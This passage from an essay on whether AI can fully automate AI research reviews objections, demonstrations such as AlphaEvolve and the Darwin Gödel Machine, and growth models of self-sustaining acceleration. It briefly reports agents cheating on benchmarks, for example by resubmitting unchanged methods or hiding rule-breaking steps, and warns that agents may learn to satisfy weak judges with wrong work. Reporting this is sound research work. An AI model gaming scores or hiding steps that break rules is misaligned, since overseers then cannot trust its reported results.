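MIRI's thought experiment is more persuasive. Suppose AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might then be 50 times faster, since the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. Even if that number is wrong, it is hard to believe there would be no speed-up. But a large speed-up could still be a single jump, with no further acceleration.

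### Compilers that stop improving

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote a sceptical New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, writes that Chiang disputes the idea that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves.

Compilers are a natural example for this side, because running a compiler on its own code soon stops producing gains, as happened with Yampolskiy's self-optimising program. But a compiler has to preserve what a program does, whereas a better training method can produce a model with new abilities.

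The compiler shows that feedback alone isn't enough for acceleration. A company whose AI researchers always looked for improvements in the same few ways might also stall, though at a much higher level than a compiler. But the compiler isn't evidence against full automation, because it was never doing research.

### The undefended growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesis as claiming that growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents will accelerate, and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. He objects that supporters have assumed accelerating growth without adequately defending it.

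Chalmers's defence of the thesis is brief. He argues that small differences in the ability to design lead to large differences in what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who gave us the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But Turing did not design a mind better than his own, and he built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, as Chollet would point out. The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

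In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument that far-superhuman AI is possible. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected the prospects for a full explosion depended largely on it.

The same reply includes a parody by a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, so the form of Good's argument can't establish its conclusion by itself. AI design may well differ from teaching, because each new class of pupils has the same kind of brain as the last, while an AI designer can change the equivalent of the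 brain. That is a reason to expect more room for improvement, but not to expect the improvement to accelerate.

Even Yudkowsky, the best-known supporter of the intelligence explosion, also identifies the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. These returns are how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Reasoning from first principles can't establish how large those returns are. This is the most serious objection to self-sustaining acceleration, but AI could fully automate AI research even if the returns were too low to sustain acceleration.

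### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some of the knowledge behind modern AI isn't in any paper or codebase. Over years of dealing with faults, staff at a chipmaker learn which adjustments keep a production line working, and no single employee understands the whole process. An AI system that had read everything published would still lack this knowledge.

New employees also lack this know-how and learn it on the job. An AI system could presumably do the same with access to the factory's records, its staff and enough trials. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are a bad guide to how long this would take, because a chip factory can't run trials as quickly as a program can play Go. On the other hand, each generation of people has to start again, as MIRI notes, whereas a company could copy what one AI system had learned to all the others.

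AI research, as defined here, doesn't include making chips. It also relies on unwritten knowledge, such as a sense of which failed experiments are worth another try, but much of the work happens on computers, where a company can record it. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt an early date. The unwritten knowledge in chipmaking would also limit any acceleration that needed a growing supply of better chips.

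### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Yampolskiy had already raised this problem, because a system that keeps improving may eventually replace most of its own code. He suggested avoiding it by using the term "recursive source-code improvement" instead. The problem is a weak objection to the possibility of AI building better AI, because none of the argument's four premises refers to a self. If one AI system designs a better one, it doesn't matter whether they count as the same system.

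It is more useful to ask who supplies the judgement. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". If people still choose the problems and notice when an approach has failed, the improving system includes them, and the process is assisted research, even if a company calls it something else. Salvaggio compares a closed loop without people to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. He also cites an experiment in which AI agents handled the engineering of a research project but didn't abandon approaches that were obviously failing.

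Salvaggio accepts that giving such a loop the variety it needs is "not an impossible task". His evidence concerns current agents, so it is evidence against an early date, and against acceleration for as long as agents have this weakness. An argument against full automation would have to explain why no machine could supply the missing judgement, which human researchers supply with their brains.

### What the argument establishes without any experiment

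Reasoning alone gives us strong grounds to think that AI could fully automate AI research, if "could" means only that this is possible given enough time. Someone who disagrees has to hold either that brains do something no machine could do, or that people will never manage to build the right machine, however long they try. Both positions are coherent, but there is little evidence for either.

The argument doesn't show that present methods are enough. All four premises would still be true if language models turned out to be a dead end and brain simulation worked in 2250. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can do AI research.

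The argument supports self-sustaining acceleration only by giving a reason to expect that intelligence above human level is possible, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest intelligence that physics allows. How fast AI systems could improve beyond human level depends on the returns to their research, which have to be measured.

The argument is also compatible with almost any date. Chalmers, who defended it in 2010, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half.

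## What existing demonstrations show

Since 2025, several research groups have set language models to work on parts of AI research and published the results. It is easy to read too much into these, because "AI improves AI" can describe anything from speeding up one slow routine to inventing a new kind of model. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. What did the system improve?
2. Who chose the goal?
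3. Who or what judged the result?
4. Did the gain make the improving system itself better at improving?

In most existing demonstrations, the AI system's work makes the system itself little or no better at AI research. A model that speeds up some training code has done useful research, but it will be no better at the job next time unless the speedup is used to improve the model or the software around it.

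### One loop, step by step

The simplest case is autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. In a description that vibecodehq quotes, Karpathy suggests giving an agent "a small but real LLM training setup" and letting it experiment overnight. The setup has three files. One prepares the data, another contains the model and its training code, and the third is a page of instructions in plain English. The loop works as follows:

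1. The agent reads the instructions, which a person has written, and the current training code.
2. It changes the training code, for example by halving the batch (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its parameters).
3. It trains the small model for five minutes on one chip.
4. An evaluation script, which the agent isn't allowed to edit, scores the trained model on text kept out of training.
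5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the earlier version. Then it goes back to step 2.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text, and lower is better. techntrek (2026) notes that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary size. If the script measured the error per token instead, an agent could improve its score just by cutting the text into shorter tokens, which are easier to predict.

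Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces a chart of one session in which an AI agent ran 83 experiments, totaling about seven hours of training, and kept 15 changes. Most were adjustments to settings, such as a higher learning rate for one part of the network. A graduate student could have made any of these changes, but probably not all of them in one night.

Some of the 15 improvements may not be real. Scores vary a little from run to run, so a rule that keeps any change that scores better will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. Other changes may help only at this scale. Halving the batch helped by fitting more adjustments into five minutes, which may not matter in a run that lasts for months. The loop also doesn't improve the agent itself, because the agent runs on a different model from the small one it is improving.

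### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on a larger scale, and some of its gains did reach the models behind it. As *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes, a user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system gives Google's Gemini models earlier programs from a database, along with their scores, and asks for changes. It then runs and scores each new version and adds it to the database. The database keeps many programs rather than only the best one, so a good idea in a mediocre program can still be used later.

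Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel (a low-level routine) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A chip has to split large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends partly on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. The engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, used AlphaEvolve to search for a rule for choosing tile sizes on half of them, and tested the rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

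These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

AlphaEvolve's other results were also useful but modest. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though other design tools independently found the same simplification. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this case, which was 56 years old.

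The saving in staff time may matter more than the 1%. Novikov and colleagues write that optimising the kernel took days instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the time engineers had needed as weeks.

The gain did benefit the system that produced it, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and works better with better models. But a 1% saving is tiny compared with yearly progress in algorithms, which cuts the compute needed for a given result by a third even at the lowest estimate given earlier, a factor of 1.5. The saving also doesn't make Gemini more capable unless Google uses it for more training or experiments.

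### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the popular picture of a program rewriting itself. It is named after the "Gödel machine" proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

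The coding agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main run, and the code that provides the model's tools and organises its work. The agent can rewrite this code, but the model never changes. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

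After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer would recognise most of the new features, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. The features also helped when the agents ran on a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

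An agent modifies itself by writing code, so getting better at coding should also make it better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version improved at first, but its gains tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Of the cases here, this is the most direct evidence that a system's gains made it better at improving itself.

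However, the researchers deliberately started with a bare agent that had only two tools, which left plenty of easy improvements. The final agent was only about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked. The procedure for choosing parent agents was also fixed.

Other systems change parts of this design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the newer Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the language model itself to future work because it takes so much compute.

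### Anthropic's test on training code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, the company gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

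This gain is far larger than AlphaEvolve's 1%, but experts had already optimised Google's kernel, whereas Anthropic's code evidently left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against focusing on the multiple or reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and it shows a large improvement in 11 months. But it doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 17 times better at research, because speed-ups multiply. Four changes that each nearly triple the speed are enough to reach a 52-fold speed-up.

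People set the goal and the checks, and the faster code isn't used to improve Claude. The test measures how good each model is at one part of AI research, but not how much the earlier models contributed to the later ones.

### Agents working on alignment

Anthropic has also given agents more freedom in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One problem they worked on is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute.

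Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead classes it with tasks that a program can score. That description seems better, because people chose the problem and the measure of success beforehand. Anthropic also concedes that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models at production scale, so part of the 97% may be specific to the experiment.

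Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took more precautions against this. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested each with about half an hour of training, and shared their results on a leaderboard. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve on any of them. The researchers also withheld a further benchmark from the agents. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on that benchmark.

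For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, covering seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average to do so. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods are scored with some random error, luck alone will put the top score above the true value by about 2.6 times the standard deviation of that error.

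Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents, which suggests that they may not need an experienced researcher to choose the method once the benchmarks exist. But people chose the faults and the benchmarks.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked as the automated researcher on an early version of Opus 4.8 itself. The resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults, with only about 2,400 training examples. AI therefore did a small part of a frontier model's training, but the trial didn't test whether that training made the model a better researcher.

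### Two unpublished research questions

In all these cases, the agents could test fairly quickly whether a change had worked. Kirgis and colleagues studied how agents do without such a test. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles its usual data.

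For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and credit for renting chips. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

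The main problem was poor judgement. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like those in the original papers, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers criticised the drafts for many of the same faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

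Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on their research, and nobody tested how a good human researcher would do in six days. But lack of time doesn't explain the results well, because both agents settled on an approach early and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

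### Why a clear score helps

Suppose that one idea in a hundred improves a model. The chance that an agent finds at least one good idea in 150 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

This is useful only if a reliable test picks out the good idea and the attempts are cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, not counting the chips for its experiments, and $150 an hour for a human researcher. A test also catches confident mistakes. If a model wrongly describes its new program as faster, AlphaEvolve runs the program and the result reveals the error.

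The advantage shrinks quickly when the judge is unreliable. Suppose the judge approves every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 150 ideas, it would approve one or two good ones and about seven bad ones, so roughly five in six approved ideas would be bad. Generating more ideas wouldn't change that proportion.

Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

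### Choosing the question and judging the answer

Someone also has to decide what the score should measure, which can take longer than the search itself. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems within hours, but mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would guide it to valid solutions. They often couldn't have written these down at the start, because many details of an experiment become clear only after the first results.

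The choice of a research question is hard to score because its value becomes clear late, if at all. A company might learn after a year that a line of research was a dead end and still not know how the alternatives would have turned out. An AI agent therefore gets very little feedback to learn from.

Judging the results can be just as hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research can look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Agents trained to satisfy judges who miss such errors might learn to produce convincing work whether or not it is correct.

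Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Models can often correct a researcher's mistakes, but always following their suggestions would also spoil many good decisions.

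How much this matters depends on how much of AI research needs such judgement. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does very well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-specified scores. If Anthropic is right, agents could do most AI research without much better judgement, but they would still need it to do all of it.

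### The cases compared

| Case | What did the system improve? | Who chose the goal? | Who or what judged the result? | Did the system get better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | The person who wrote the instructions | A fixed score | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Kernels, job scheduling, a chip circuit, mathematical constructions | Google's staff and outside mathematicians | Automatic tests, plus experts in some cases | Very slightly, through cheaper training of Gemini |
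| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own agent code | The researchers | Coding benchmarks | Yes, around a fixed model |
| Anthropic's training-code task | The speed of a small training program | Anthropic | A timer and correctness checks | No |
| Anthropic's weak-supervision agents | A way for a weak model to supervise a strong one | Anthropic | The share of the gap closed | No |
| Chen and colleagues' agents | Ten faults, mostly in small models | The researchers | Benchmarks, including a hidden one | Not tested |
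| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | Answers to two research questions | The original papers' authors | The same authors, who rejected both papers | No |

Every case supports the claim that AI can assist with AI research. None demonstrates full automation, not even the last, in which agents did all the engineering, because people chose the goal each time. The successes are only indirect evidence that full automation is possible, since they show that machines can do some of the necessary work. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine and, much more weakly, AlphaEvolve provide evidence about self-sustaining acceleration. They show that one improvement can help produce the next, but not that this effect is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

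A single success is enough to prove that AI can do a component of the work. AlphaEvolve, for example, showed that a language model can improve the code used to train it. But full automation depends on every component, so it can't happen until the last one is automated. If AI research had ten components and agents could do nine of them, the tenth might take another six months or another thirty years, and we couldn't tell which from the nine successes.

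Anthropic's training-code task is more useful for predicting timing than a single demonstration, because the company repeats it with each model and can measure the rate of improvement. But that rate applies to speeding up code against a clear test, and models may improve much more slowly at choosing good questions. The two rejected papers don't establish a date either, since they show only what two models could do in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. If they continue with each new generation, the results will show how quickly agents are improving at the part of research they currently do worst.

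## Working out whether the improvement would speed itself up

Fully automating AI research would give an AI company an enormous research staff, but progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating afterwards. Each software improvement lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up the search for the next one. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next one also takes more work. If the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, progress is fastest just after full automation and then slows.

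The initial jump could be large either way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips needed to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number will rise to many millions within a few years. The first fully automated researchers might be so slow and expensive that ten million copies did no more than a few thousand human experts, but software improvements would soon cut the cost. Forethought's rough guess is that the efficiency of AI software would then double every month or two, instead of about every six months.

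### Counting papers

Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

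Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. They then last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If the pattern continued, the intervals would shrink so fast that an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model from which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but to rule one out, they would have to show that each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the last.

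### The dividing line at 1

The feedback strength, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient.

The simplest model has two equations. The first is the one given earlier, in which AI labour L is compute C times efficiency A. In the second, E is cumulative research effort, measured in suitable units:

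L = C × A

A = Eʳ

Labour adds to E, a larger E raises A, and a higher A supplies more labour. With C fixed, the time that each doubling takes follows in four steps:

1. To double A, the researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r).
2. They start each doubling with 2^(1/r) times as much past effort as they started the previous one, so they also need 2^(1/r) times as much new effort.
3. They have twice as much labour to supply it, because A has doubled.
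4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. Forethought's two toy cases correspond to r values of about 0.6 and 1.7.

The table starts from a first doubling of six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the pace before full automation.

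| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.87 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 28.5 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| First ten doublings together | 148 months | 60 months | 35 months |
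| All doublings together | No limit | No limit | 46 months |

When r is 1.25, each interval is about 13% shorter than the last, so the intervals add up to a finite total of 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite efficiency at that point. Efficiency can't be infinite, so the model must stop being accurate some time before then.

The two outcomes also look fairly similar at first. After two years, the company with an r of 1.25 has completed five doublings and the company with an r of 0.8 has completed three. An outsider with noisy data could easily mistake one company for the other.

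The derivation assumes constant returns at any moment, meaning that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. In practice, some of them would duplicate each other's efforts. On the other hand, AI researchers in the model become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

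Progress can still be very fast while it is slowing. Forethought considers a case where the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Forethought very roughly compares that to a year of current progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined, except that it would happen when AI could already do all of AI research.

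### What past software progress suggests

The definition of r doesn't depend on who does the research, so Forethought estimated it from research by people. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is roughly the first rate divided by the second. For example, the efficiency of a typical class of algorithms improved by 28% a year over several decades, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

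| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gave the most weight to the estimate of r for image recognition, because that field is closest to modern AI. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose preliminary analysis suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Forethought then raised it by up to a factor of two, because better training methods multiply with later improvements such as fine-tuning. It added up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Its best guess was an r of roughly 1 to 4.

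These estimates are weak evidence. Even the image recognition range includes values below 1, and the upward adjustments rest mostly on judgement. The image recognition data also measure the compute needed to train an AI system, whereas the simple model depends on the compute needed to run one. The most serious problem is that compute grew throughout the period. If larger experiments produced some of the gains that the calculation attributes to researchers, the estimates of r are too high.

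For this reason, Forethought lowered its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips stays fixed. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, the first three take three and a half years. At 2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and any number of them would fit into less than 21 months. The data therefore don't settle whether progress would accelerate, although Forethought considered it "at least decently likely".

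An r above 1 means that improvement would speed itself up only if the improved product also supplies the research labour. By a similar calculation, r has been about 7 for computing hardware, but better chips did not lead to a hardware explosion, because the chips couldn't do the research.

r must eventually fall, because there is presumably a physical limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Forethought doubts that the first fully automated researchers would be close to that limit. Their training would probably use far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for more efficient learning. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites an estimate by Tom Davidson that takes such limits into account. In March 2025, he thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one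 year, and that ten years' worth was possible.

### Experiments and scale

If the AI workforce grows while compute stays fixed, many of the new researchers will be waiting for experiments to finish, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. One way round this is more efficient software, which reduces the compute each experiment needs and so lets a fixed data centre run more of them. Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with plenty of time could check designs for mistakes beforehand and stop failing runs early. They could also focus on prompts and the software around a model, which need few large experiments.

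Forethought, which suggests these workarounds, concedes that they could still be slower than having more chips. How much slower depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices but got inconclusive results.

A more fundamental problem is that some methods show their worth only at large scale. Earlier estimates of algorithmic progress treated better methods and more compute as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence from Gundlach and others that this is wrong, and give an extreme alternative, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

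capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Under these conditions, millions of AI researchers could make brilliant discoveries and the next model would hardly improve.

But researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected more compute every year. If compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic groups with few chips already do. We can't tell from past data how many of these methods exist.

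Progress could also be rapid in one part of the work and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others. Suppose that two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced its compute use to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Similarly, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that use.

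METR found something similar when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but the returns to spending on them diminished much more slowly. This suggests buying more agent time wouldn't have kept progress going on that task, though better agents might find improvements these ones missed.

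Even sustained acceleration could be limited to some kinds of work. AI systems might get better and better at optimising training code, which is quick to test, without improving as fast at work that is hard to check. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but the economy might not change much.

### The time between generations

A new training method helps with further research only once someone has trained a model with it, and training the most powerful models takes months. If every generation has to wait for a long training run, the intervals between generations can't keep shrinking as they do in the simple model.

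Forethought replies that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If training takes two months and becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could cut the run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. Some improvements, such as better tools around the model, need no new training run. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but acknowledges that shortening every run might use up too much of the gain.

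Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that capability can't become infinite on a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes three months, only 12 fit into three years, and 12 finite improvements give a finite result, however large each one is. But if the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year, and capability passes every level even if each generation adds only the same small amount.

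Suppose that in the earlier example, with an r of 1.25, no doubling can take less than a month. The doubling time falls to that minimum after 13 doublings, or about 39 months, and from then on efficiency doubles once a month. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite at 46 months, but by then it has doubled 20 times, to about a million times its starting level.

Ord also finds a kind of growth that the standard models leave out. These models usually make the speed of improvement proportional to some power of A. (Ord calls the power r, which is not the r used here, though the threshold is 1 for both.) Under that formula, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date. If the speed is instead proportional to A × log A, capability outgrows every exponential but stays finite. For example, it might square at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million.

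Ord takes this as a reason to think infinite growth is somewhat less likely than the standard models imply. It is a weak objection to self-sustaining acceleration, which requires only that progress keep speeding up for some time.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research, with the number

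R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI would raise research productivity if none of the gain were lost, χ is the fraction of that gain left after the development process, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, half of that gain is left, and further progress becomes 1% harder. R is then 1.5, and the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If only a quarter of the gain is left, R is 0.75 and the effects die away.

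The fraction χ does not measure how autonomous the AI is. A company where people quickly check and adopt what its models produce could have a high χ. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all their own engineering, but reviewers rejected both papers, so little of that work would have reached a successor model. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such friction gets worse as companies add agents and compute, with more work lost or repeated. If so, χ would fall as the workforce grew.

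In Burtsev's basic model, more money, staff or compute speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that R is above 1. A company's R could also rise above 1 without any visible change for a while, because amplification is very slow when R is only slightly above 1.

The length of the development cycle then limits how fast the effects can grow. If R is 1.2, they grow by at most 20% per cycle and take almost four cycles to double. Doubling takes about 23 months with a six-month cycle, however many researchers the company has, and less than four months with a one-month cycle. This limit is a more practical form of Ord's point because it applies long before anything approaches infinity.

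Burtsev expects σ to rise as researchers exhaust a given approach, so a period of amplification can end by itself. A major scientific advance could start another. R can also be above 1 for a group of companies when it is below 1 for each of them. Suppose two companies copy each other's methods, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across the two companies, although neither could sustain the process alone. Measurements at a single company could therefore miss acceleration across the industry.

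### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have a closely related condition that is easier to fill in with data. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three of them:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

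Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, so it corresponds to r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. Their value is at the bottom of Forethought's main range, partly because they count both compute and people as research effort.

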